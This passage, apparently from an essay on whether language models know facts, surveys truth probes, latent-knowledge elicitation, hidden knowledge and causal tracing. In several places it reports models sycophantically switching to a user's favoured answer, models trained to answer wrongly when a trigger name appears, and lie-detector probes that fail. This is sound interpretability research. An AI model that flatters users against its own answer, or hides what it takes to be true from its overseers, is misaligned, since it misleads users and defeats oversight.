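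First, the truth condition is unchanged, so when a model outputs "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the tower has to be there. Second, the model needs an instrumental belief. We can credit it with one because of what it does with its instrument, without supposing that it understands towers or cities as a human does. Third, the instrument's reliable success justifies the belief. On this reading, a model that meets all three conditions has instrumental knowledge of where the tower is.

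The condition on belief matters most, and a search engine is a good test of it. Someone types "where is the Eiffel Tower", and the engine returns a page with the answer "Paris". The answer is correct, and the engine is reliable on such questions. If an instrumental belief is only a reliable tendency to produce a true sentence, the search engine has one, and it knows where the tower is. A defender could accept this, as Fagin and colleagues accept that a wire can know facts in their sense, but the notion then wouldn't distinguish language models from much simpler technology.

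A defender of instrumental belief could instead require a wider ability. A search engine retrieves a sentence that somebody else wrote, and given "Eiffel Tower Rome hotels" it may just list hotels in Rome. A good language model is likely to point out that the tower is in Paris, and it can also use the location to plan a day's sightseeing. The two differ in the range of things they do with the fact, not in how reliably they answer one question. Instrumental belief would then need a condition like the one about relevant consequences in the definition based on predictive accuracy.

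The condition on justification gives implausible results for a model that is reliable in only one domain. Suppose a model is right about famous landmarks 99% of the time and about minor engineers' birthplaces 40% of the time. If users ask about each equally often, its overall accuracy is 69.5%, which seems too low to justify its answer about the Eiffel Tower. If users stopped asking about engineers, its overall accuracy would rise to 99%, and it would then count as knowing where the tower is, even though its weights had not changed.

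Assessing reliability domain by domain is more sensible, so that this model counts as knowing about landmarks but not about birthplaces. But the domains can't be too narrow. If a domain contains only the question of where the Eiffel Tower is, any model that always answers it with "Paris" is perfectly reliable, including one that says "Paris" in reply to everything. The WikiProfile results suggest a principled way to define domains, by grouping questions according to features that affect accuracy, such as how obscure the fact is and which way round the question goes.

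Piccinini and Hetherington also treat knowing a fact as a kind of ability, but a more demanding one. On their account, knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris means knowing how to represent that fact, how to ground the representation in the fact itself, and how to use it to guide action when needed. The person must also store traces of the representation. A search engine that only matches words to pages would probably not qualify. We can't tell from a language model's accuracy whether it qualifies, because the account requires a particular kind of inner state behind the right answers.

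### Same answers, different mechanisms

Systems that give the same answers can work in different ways. Martin Davies, a philosopher who wrote about people's unspoken knowledge of grammar, distinguished knowing a rule from merely conforming to it. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, however it produces them. For example, two programs could both conform to the rule that a landmark is in France if its city is. One stores the city of each landmark and the country of each city, and combines the two. The other stores "France" separately for every French landmark. Asking any number of questions about which landmarks are in France would not distinguish the programs.

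Coda-Forno and colleagues reduced the reversal curse in real networks by changing the form of training. In one version, the model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden, followed by the full sentence, and learns to predict the full sentence. To predict a hidden name at the start, it has to use the words that came after the name. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to between 17% and 99.5%, depending on the data. When training never required the model to predict the name that came first, accuracy fell to zero.

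The successful models could answer correctly in either direction, but their answers didn't show whether they had stored each fact once or as two separate entries. The researchers then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately. Their method could have missed a more complicated connection, and the models were small, with at most 4 billion weights.

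Block's lookup table is the extreme case. It would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers who wrote out the conversations. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Such a table would be far too large to store, even if it held only the tiny fraction of sequences that make sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Block needed the table to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. For an actual model, good answers to enough new questions do rule out a complete table, since it would not fit in the weights.

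The objection is stronger against a claim about one fact than against a claim about many. There are perhaps a few thousand common ways to ask where the Eiffel Tower is, and a model could easily store an answer to each, so correct answers to a hundred paraphrases are weaker evidence than one might expect. Questions that combine facts are harder to answer from a table because their number grows quickly. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. If a model can answer hundreds of unusual questions of this kind, such as whether someone could walk from the Eiffel Tower to Napoleon's tomb before lunch, it probably didn't store each answer separately, though its answers don't show what mechanism it uses instead.

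### Whether dispositions are enough

Some philosophers would reply that this search for a mechanism misunderstands belief. We credit other people with beliefs without examining their brains. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to fit a certain profile of dispositions closely enough. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris tends to say so when asked, to conclude that it is in France, and to feel surprised if she sees it in Rome. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On either view, having a belief consists largely in being disposed to answer accordingly across enough situations, so the answers wouldn't be mere symptoms of a hidden belief.

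Schwitzgebel's view deals well with the mixed results. A person can fit the profile for a belief in some respects and not in others, and he thinks there may then be no yes-or-no answer to whether she holds the belief. GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. One can describe what the model could and couldn't do without settling whether it believed that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother.

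But his profile includes conscious experience, such as the feeling of surprise, and writing "How surprising!" doesn't establish that a model feels anything. So on his view, a model's answers can show at most that it fits part of the profile. A simpler dispositional view could leave out experience, just as Chalmers's generalized attitudes can be attributed to a system without assuming it has a mind.

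Dennett's view has no such requirement, and it suits language models better. If we assume that a chatbot believes the tower is in Paris and wants to help, we can predict that it will correct a user who plans to see the tower during a weekend in Rome. The prediction can fail when the model is writing fiction, but then we would revise our assumption about what it is trying to do, as we would with a novelist. On this view, Block's table would seem to have beliefs too, since the same predictions would succeed. That is an awkward result for a theory of belief, but it matters little for judging actual models, because none of them could be such a table.

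The reply is therefore right that a large and varied body of answers can support a claim about belief without any examination of the weights. The mechanism still matters, however, because a tester can sample only some of the dispositions. Suppose that two models give identical answers, but one stores the Eiffel Tower's location once, while the other stores it separately for questions about the tower and questions about the city. The tower then moves to Lyon, and a developer trains both models on sentences that begin "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon". Afterwards the first may answer every question correctly, while the second may say that the tower is in Lyon but still name it when asked for the most famous tower in Paris. How a system would respond to news is one of the dispositions that make up a belief, so even someone who thinks that belief consists only of dispositions has a reason to find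 out how the model stores the fact.

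## Reading what a model takes to be true from its activations

Two models that give the same answers can store a fact in different ways, so some researchers look inside the network instead of asking it questions. Their usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts something about that text. A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations alone, without seeing the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

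### How a truth probe works

A researcher starts with statements that she knows to be true or false, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". She runs each statement $x$ through the model and records the activations at one layer, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability:

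$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $\theta$ and the constant to reduce a logarithmic penalty like the one used to train language models, and leaves the language model unchanged. The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe scores a statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. A simpler method is to average the activations for the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and use the difference as the direction.

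A probe's high score on the statements it was trained on isn't evidence that the model represents whether they are true. Llama 3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe with that many weights and a constant can almost always fit any labelling of 8,193 statements, even a random one. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on.

A researcher also has to rule out easier ways for a truth probe to succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and compares them with classifiers that receive only the words of the prompt or only its length. If a classifier that counts words could separate true statements from false ones equally well, we would learn little about the model from a truth probe's success. A probe might also detect plausibility, because a language model may assign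 a higher probability to "in Paris" than to "in Rome" whether or not it represents truth. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dataset that Marks and Tegmark built to study this, made up of non-factual text with likely and unlikely continuations. A probe trained on it learns plausibility alone. The better that probe separates true factual statements from false ones, the weaker a truth probe's success is as evidence that the model represents truth.

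According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues built a truth probe in 2024 that correctly classified 94% of new, simple, unambiguous statements as true or false, using activations from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Information about truth was therefore available well before the model produced any output.

### What a successful probe shows

Suppose that half of the test statements are true and the probe correctly classifies 94% of the true ones and 94% of the false ones. When it classifies a statement as true, the probability that the statement is true is 0.94. An analyst can treat all the activations that the probe classifies as "true" as one local state. That state makes it probable that the statement is true but doesn't guarantee it, so it counts as external knowledge only in the weaker, statistical sense. The probe's output provides about 0.67 bits of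 usable information out of a possible 1.

The 0.94 figure applies only to statements like those in the test. If only a tenth of the statements were true, about 64% of those the same probe labeled "true" would be true. The probe might not work at all on other kinds of statements.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't rely on that evidence when she says how old she is. Similarly, a model's activations could carry information about truth that has no effect on its output.

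### Four requirements for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an inner state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that nothing in a language model meets these requirements. If so, they think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

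Accuracy requires that what researchers read from the state is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. A state that marked "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true equally often would fail. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well at its tasks. The requirement covers only well-settled matters, so a model doesn't have to be right about string theory. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

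A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth on any set of well-settled facts. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true, but it is also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of those properties would label it true.

Coherence requires the state to treat related statements consistently. If it marks "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true, it should mark "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" as false and mark paraphrases the same way as the originals. It should also be consistent on combinations, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris and Proust was a French author". Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes failed this requirement. They were accurate, but their training statements contained no negations. In an earlier paper, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and accuracy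 fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

A small example shows how such a failure can happen. Suppose that a model has just two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the same for affirmative sentences but reversed for negated ones:

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
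|---|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The tower is in Rome | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The tower is not in Rome | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The tower is not in Paris | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the training data contains only affirmative sentences, both activations predict truth perfectly, so a probe will probably give them equal weight and use their sum. That sum is zero for every negated sentence, so the probe can only guess on those. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences would lead the probe to rely on the first activation, which tracks truth in all four cases. Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional structure in real models that explains the earlier failures with negation. A probe can therefore fail on new statements because of the choice of training data, even if the model has a consistent representation of truth.

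Researchers have changed their methods in response. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, prioritizes how well a probe works on data unlike its training data.

Uniformity requires that researchers can read the state in the same way for every subject. A state they could read for statements about numbers but not about cities would not be uniform. Marks and Tegmark tested probes across different kinds of statement and found some evidence against uniformity. The direction for truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. One hypothesis they considered was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth.

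Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, which makes a state useful to the people studying it. With uniformity, a researcher could apply a probe to subjects where she doesn't know the answers. But it seems less essential to belief than the other conditions. If a model stored truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers, and used both properly, it would be odd to deny that it had beliefs about either.

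Use requires that the model rely on the state when it works out what to output, as an agent relies on a belief. Information that doesn't affect the output fails this requirement. Researchers can test for use by changing the model's activations. Suppose that a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using them. Marks and Tegmark tried a more direct test, altering supposed truth representations to see whether the model's judgments of "true" or "false" changed.

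The right effect is hard to specify in general, because a model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with accurate beliefs but would output different things.

### Harding's conditions

In 2023 Harding asked when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein report that she set three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and it must be possible for them to misrepresent the property. The second condition is easier to test for grammar than for truth. If the activations for "People" represent a plural, changing them to represent a singular should make the model predict "is" next instead of "are".

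Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition to their accuracy condition, and her use condition to their own use condition. Their coherence and uniformity conditions have no counterpart in her account, since whether one noun is plural logically implies little about other nouns. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because any representation of truth can assign the wrong truth value.

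The condition is still worth stating separately because it distinguishes belief from external knowledge. Unlike external knowledge, a belief can be false. So if a model has a false belief about where a minor engineer was born, a probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly should classify the false statement as true. A researcher who trains her probe to match the facts will count this as an error.

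### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They relied on coherence instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into two statements, such as "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? Yes" and "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris? No". It subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises the average of:

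$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises noncommittal probabilities. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, adjusted so that each answer was chosen equally often. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. The method can't determine which of its two groups is the true one, so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

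Burns and colleagues also put incorrectly answered questions before the real ones to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have had the right answer internally in some cases where it gave the wrong one. However, they point out that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse only because the prompt was unusual.

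The method's weakness is that many features besides truth are coherent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the minimum penalty. For example, a probe could give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms of the penalty would then be zero for every question. The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

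Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training does find irrelevant features. They used the language model Chinchilla to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes were still coherent, but they perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead.

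In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on the relevant topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a researcher who didn't have the right answers would have had no way to choose between them.

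### Stronger probes and stronger tests

Probes trained with labels have since become much better. The most informative recent results come from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, they trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical.

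They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on and also worked well on the other four kinds. This is much better evidence for uniformity than earlier studies had found.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of which was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the new answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and compared these cases with ones in which the model kept its original answer.

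This test assumes that the model still takes its first answer to be true. But a person may sincerely change her mind when a stranger with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with her answer, and the model may have done the same. The low score therefore can't by itself show that the probes failed to read what the model took to be true, because the model may not have been lying.

In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. A probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would mislabel nearly every case and score near 0, while one that tracked what the user expected would score near 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither and that the prompt disrupted whatever they had been detecting.

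When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, it worked well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one kind of statement can fail to find them. The toy example with negation supports the second conclusion. But the combined probe also learned to classify true statements as lies when the prompt asked for dishonesty, so it would be misleading to say that it detects truth. It may be more accurate to say that it detects "doing what the user expects of an honest speaker, or of a dishonest one."

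Ying and colleagues also explain why two probes can look unrelated and still agree. Researchers usually compare probe directions by the angle between them, and earlier studies had found truth directions for different tasks to be nearly at right angles. But activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, where differences between the probes don't matter. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are two probe directions and $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary, the corrected measure of similarity is:

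$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred to other datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. So perpendicular probe directions are weak evidence that a model lacks a common representation of truth.

The results on use were much weaker. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the computation of the smaller Llama-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the model made the right answer than a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. So the general direction did well on uniformity but didn't affect answers as a belief would, and the specific ones had a small effect in the expected direction but weren't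 uniform. On this evidence, no single direction meets all four requirements.

Models may represent truth in some form because doing so can help them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a very small network trained on text in which true statements tend to occur together, as do false ones. A passage that has already put the Eiffel Tower in Rome is more likely to contain other errors, so a network can predict the rest better if it tracks whether the passage has been accurate. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. Experiments with ordinary pretrained models supported the same explanation. However, the improvement in prediction comes partly from tracking the reliability of the text, which isn't the same as the truth of each sentence.

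Other recent work is less encouraging about coherence. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that models' representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. It compares linear probes with more flexible ones and with asking the model directly whether a statement is correct. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines how detectors fail during role play and rely on spurious correlations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that developers mostly use probes as a low-compute first check, which triggers a more compute-intensive classifier to avoid false alarms. This use is sensible because probes often detect something relevant but can't be trusted to detect truth.

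### Whose beliefs a probe reads

People supply the labels for a probe, which creates an ambiguity that Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond without changing the picture on the screen. The system's inner state could contain the information that the diamond is gone, so its owners want to train a "reporter", a program that reads this state and answers their questions.

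The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that reads what the system takes to be true gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. The two differ only when people are mistaken, which is when the owners need the reporter. More training examples of the same kind won't help, because both reporters get all of them right.

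Christiano and colleagues posed this as a theoretical problem about the worst case. It also applies to ordinary truth probes, which could be tracking what is true, what people believe, or what the model takes to be true. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing a probe on statements where the three differ. The table shows how a perfect probe of each kind would classify three statements.

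| Statement | Probe for truth | Probe for what most people believe | Probe for what the model takes to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | true | true | true |
| Gustave Eiffel made the first sketch of the tower | false | true | false |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon | false | false | true |

Maurice Koechlin, an engineer at Eiffel's company, drew the first sketch of the Eiffel Tower. The second row covers a hypothetical case in which many people don't know this but the model learned it from its training text. The third covers one in which developers have trained the model on many documents that place the tower in Lyon. They would need separate evidence that the training worked, such as the model now telling visitors to the tower to take a train to Lyon.

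Testing a probe on common misconceptions can help distinguish whether it tracks truth or popular belief, but not whether it tracks truth or the researcher's own beliefs, since she knows which statements are misconceptions. To test that, she could have other people label scenes from a camera while withholding some information from them. She would train the probe only on scenes that hadn't fooled the labellers, then test it on scenes where someone had doctored the picture and the model had other evidence of what happened. If the probe gave the labellers' mistaken answers, it would be predicting human belief.

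Characters' opinions create a similar problem. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* builds on the view that language models infer what kind of person would have produced a text, including that person's beliefs. A model continuing a letter from someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome needs to represent that belief to predict the letter well. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe picked up the opinion of a character named Alice, and they expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods that use no labels.

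One way to test whether a probe only tracks a model's output is to train the model to answer wrongly in recognisable circumstances, as with the "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Suppose a model answers questions about landmarks correctly except when a certain name appears in the prompt. If a probe trained on ordinary prompts still classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true when that name appears, the probe isn't just tracking what the model is about to output. That result would support the claim that the model retains the information. It would be weaker evidence about what the model takes to be true when the name appears, because activations can carry information that the model isn't using.

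### Answers a model ranks first but doesn't give

If a probe can find correct answers that a model doesn't output, the model may know more than its answers suggest. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$. Let $S$ be some method of scoring answers using the model. The degree of knowledge is the fraction of the $N$ pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

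$$K_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question. A model has perfect knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is if "Paris" and "the city of Paris" always score higher than "Lyon", "Rome" and every other city. The calculation is the same as AUROC, but for one question at a time. That makes it a better test than classifying statements from many questions, where a probe could do well by detecting which questions the model finds hard.

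How much a model knows depends on the method used to score answers. Gekhman and colleagues call the knowledge external when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal when they come from its activations. (This sense of "external" is unrelated to Fagin, Halpern and Vardi's.) A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its activations ranks answers better than every method that uses its output probabilities.

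They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They left out questions about where things are located, because these can have several right answers, such as a city or a country. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then compared a linear probe with three external methods. Two used the probability that the model would produce the answer, and in the third they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

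The probe did best for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average score was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external method, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

The practical gain was smaller. When the models chose the most probable word at each step, they answered correctly 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32% when the correct answer was added to any list that lacked it, but this requires already knowing the answer.

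One of their examples shows that ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, as their definition requires, is weaker than taking the correct answers to be true. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the incorrect ones, so Gemma had perfect internal knowledge by the definition. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 and "Volvo" only 0.080. If it were used as a truth probe, it would have classified every answer as more likely false than true.

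The probe was trained on labelled data, so some of the knowledge might have come from the probe rather than the language model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that didn't appear in the test, and removed questions that could have given away test answers. For example, if the test asked whom someone had married, they removed the question asking whom that person's spouse had married. The probe worked almost as well with half as much training data. A linear probe can't learn whom one person married from data about other people's marriages, so that information must come from the language model, unless the answer can be guessed.

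Some answers could be guessed from the wording of the question. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, but they kept the one about "Volvo B58" because it contains only half of "Volvo Buses". A probe could rank that answer highly by learning that manufacturers' names often appear in the names of their products. It could also learn what correct answers to each kind of question tend to look like, since the training and test questions were of the same four kinds. To measure how much these shortcuts matter, one could train the same classifier on only the words of the questions and answers, and train another probe on one kind of question and test it on the rest.

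The comparison also favoured the probe, because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external methods weren't. Knowledge counts as hidden only if the probe beats every external method, and the study tested only three. If the model did as well as the probe after the same training in judging answers, the knowledge would not be hidden in this sense. The study is therefore good evidence that the activations contained information about correct answers that was missing from the models' outputs under ordinary prompting, but weaker evidence that no way of using their outputs would have revealed it.

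The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in much larger models, without using a probe, also suggest that models hold facts they don't always express. Ranking and recall tests don't show whether the information a probe finds is what produces the model's correct answers.

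## Showing that a stored fact causes the answer

To find out what produces a model's answer, researchers intervene by changing something inside the model and checking whether the answer changes too. They need this kind of evidence to show that a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. They also need it to show that a model has knowledge under an account by Martin Davies, the philosopher who distinguished knowing a rule from merely conforming to it.

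### Between a written rule and mere conformity

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge to language models. A program might answer questions about landmarks from a database that contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". This is explicit knowledge, because a programmer can read the fact off the database and the stored sentence causes the answer. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to the fact. Nobody can simply read the fact off the system, but something inside it corresponds to the fact and causes the answers.

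Davies's notion of tacit knowledge requires only the right causal structure. Michael Polanyi used the term for something more demanding, which involves having a body and meaning what one does. Thalmann (2026) argues in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?* that a network has no tacit knowledge of this kind.

Budding explains his three conditions with a toy network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions. The condition of semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to represent something. Budding thinks text plainly meets this condition, since words conventionally refer to things.

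The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires answers that follow a common pattern to have a common cause. "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" should both lead to "Paris" through one component, which Davies calls a "causal common factor". Prompts about the Brandenburg Gate should depend on a different component. A network that had memorised every prompt separately could give the same answers without meeting this condition.

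Syntactic structure links the other two. "Syntactic" here refers to physical properties, not grammar. All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some physical property that sends them to the same component.

Interventions can test for causal systematicity. If one component lies behind all the answers about the tower, changing it should change all of them, but not the answer that the Brandenburg Gate is in Berlin. In the network that memorised its prompts, changing one entry would change only one answer. Quine objected to the linguist Noam Chomsky that many sets of rules fit the same behaviour, and asked how anyone could say which set guides a speaker who can't state any of them. Davies can reply that two systems that behave alike can still respond differently when someone changes their internal components.

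None of the three conditions requires the model's answer to be true. A model in which one component caused the answer "Rome" to every question about the tower would meet them all, so a model can tacitly know something false in this sense. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge should be called knowledge. Some philosophers object that knowing the capital of France requires a concept of France, and that people can use a belief in many more situations than a tacit rule of grammar.

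Davies himself denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. A network represents an input as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that the same component handles both.

Budding replies that Davies's condition is too strict. She thinks it is enough for similar inputs to have nearby representations, and she credits this to the embedding layer, which replaces each token with a list of numbers. She concedes more than she has to for the simplest prompts. In models like GPT-2, a token's first list of numbers depends only on the token and its position, so two prompts that contain "Eiffel Tower" start with nearly the same numbers for those words, which is close to the shared property Davies wanted. "The iron tower built for the 1889 World's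 Fair" is a harder case, because the network has to work out which tower the phrase refers to. Only experiments can settle whether this description then engages the same component as the name.

### Restoring a lost answer

Budding's evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses a method called causal tracing to study GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

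In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less probable. Then they repeat the corrupted run but put one of the clean activations back. If $o$ is the right answer, the effect of restoring that activation is:

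$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499, or about 54% of the lost probability. That activation would then have carried enough information about the landmark for the rest of the network to recover much of the probability of "Seattle".

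Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name, such as "Needle", brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. The effect at this early site was a new discovery. Activations just before the answer also had a large effect, but this is unsurprising, since the answer has to be there by then.

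Most of the effect at the earlier site came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process each token's numbers separately. Their contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers then froze the feed-forward modules in their corrupted state and restored activations in the layers below. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so information from those layers apparently has to pass through the feed-forward modules to produce the answer. Freezing attention didn't produce the same pattern.

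From this they proposed a mechanism. When the model reaches the end of a landmark's name, feed-forward modules in the middle layers take in a pattern that stands for the landmark and add properties the model has memorised about it. Attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to choose the next word.

### Putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by changing the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated one weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward module as a memory that pairs keys with values. A key $k$ is the pattern of activations for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. Multiplying the key by $W$ gives a value $Wk$, the pattern that carries the subject's properties to later layers.

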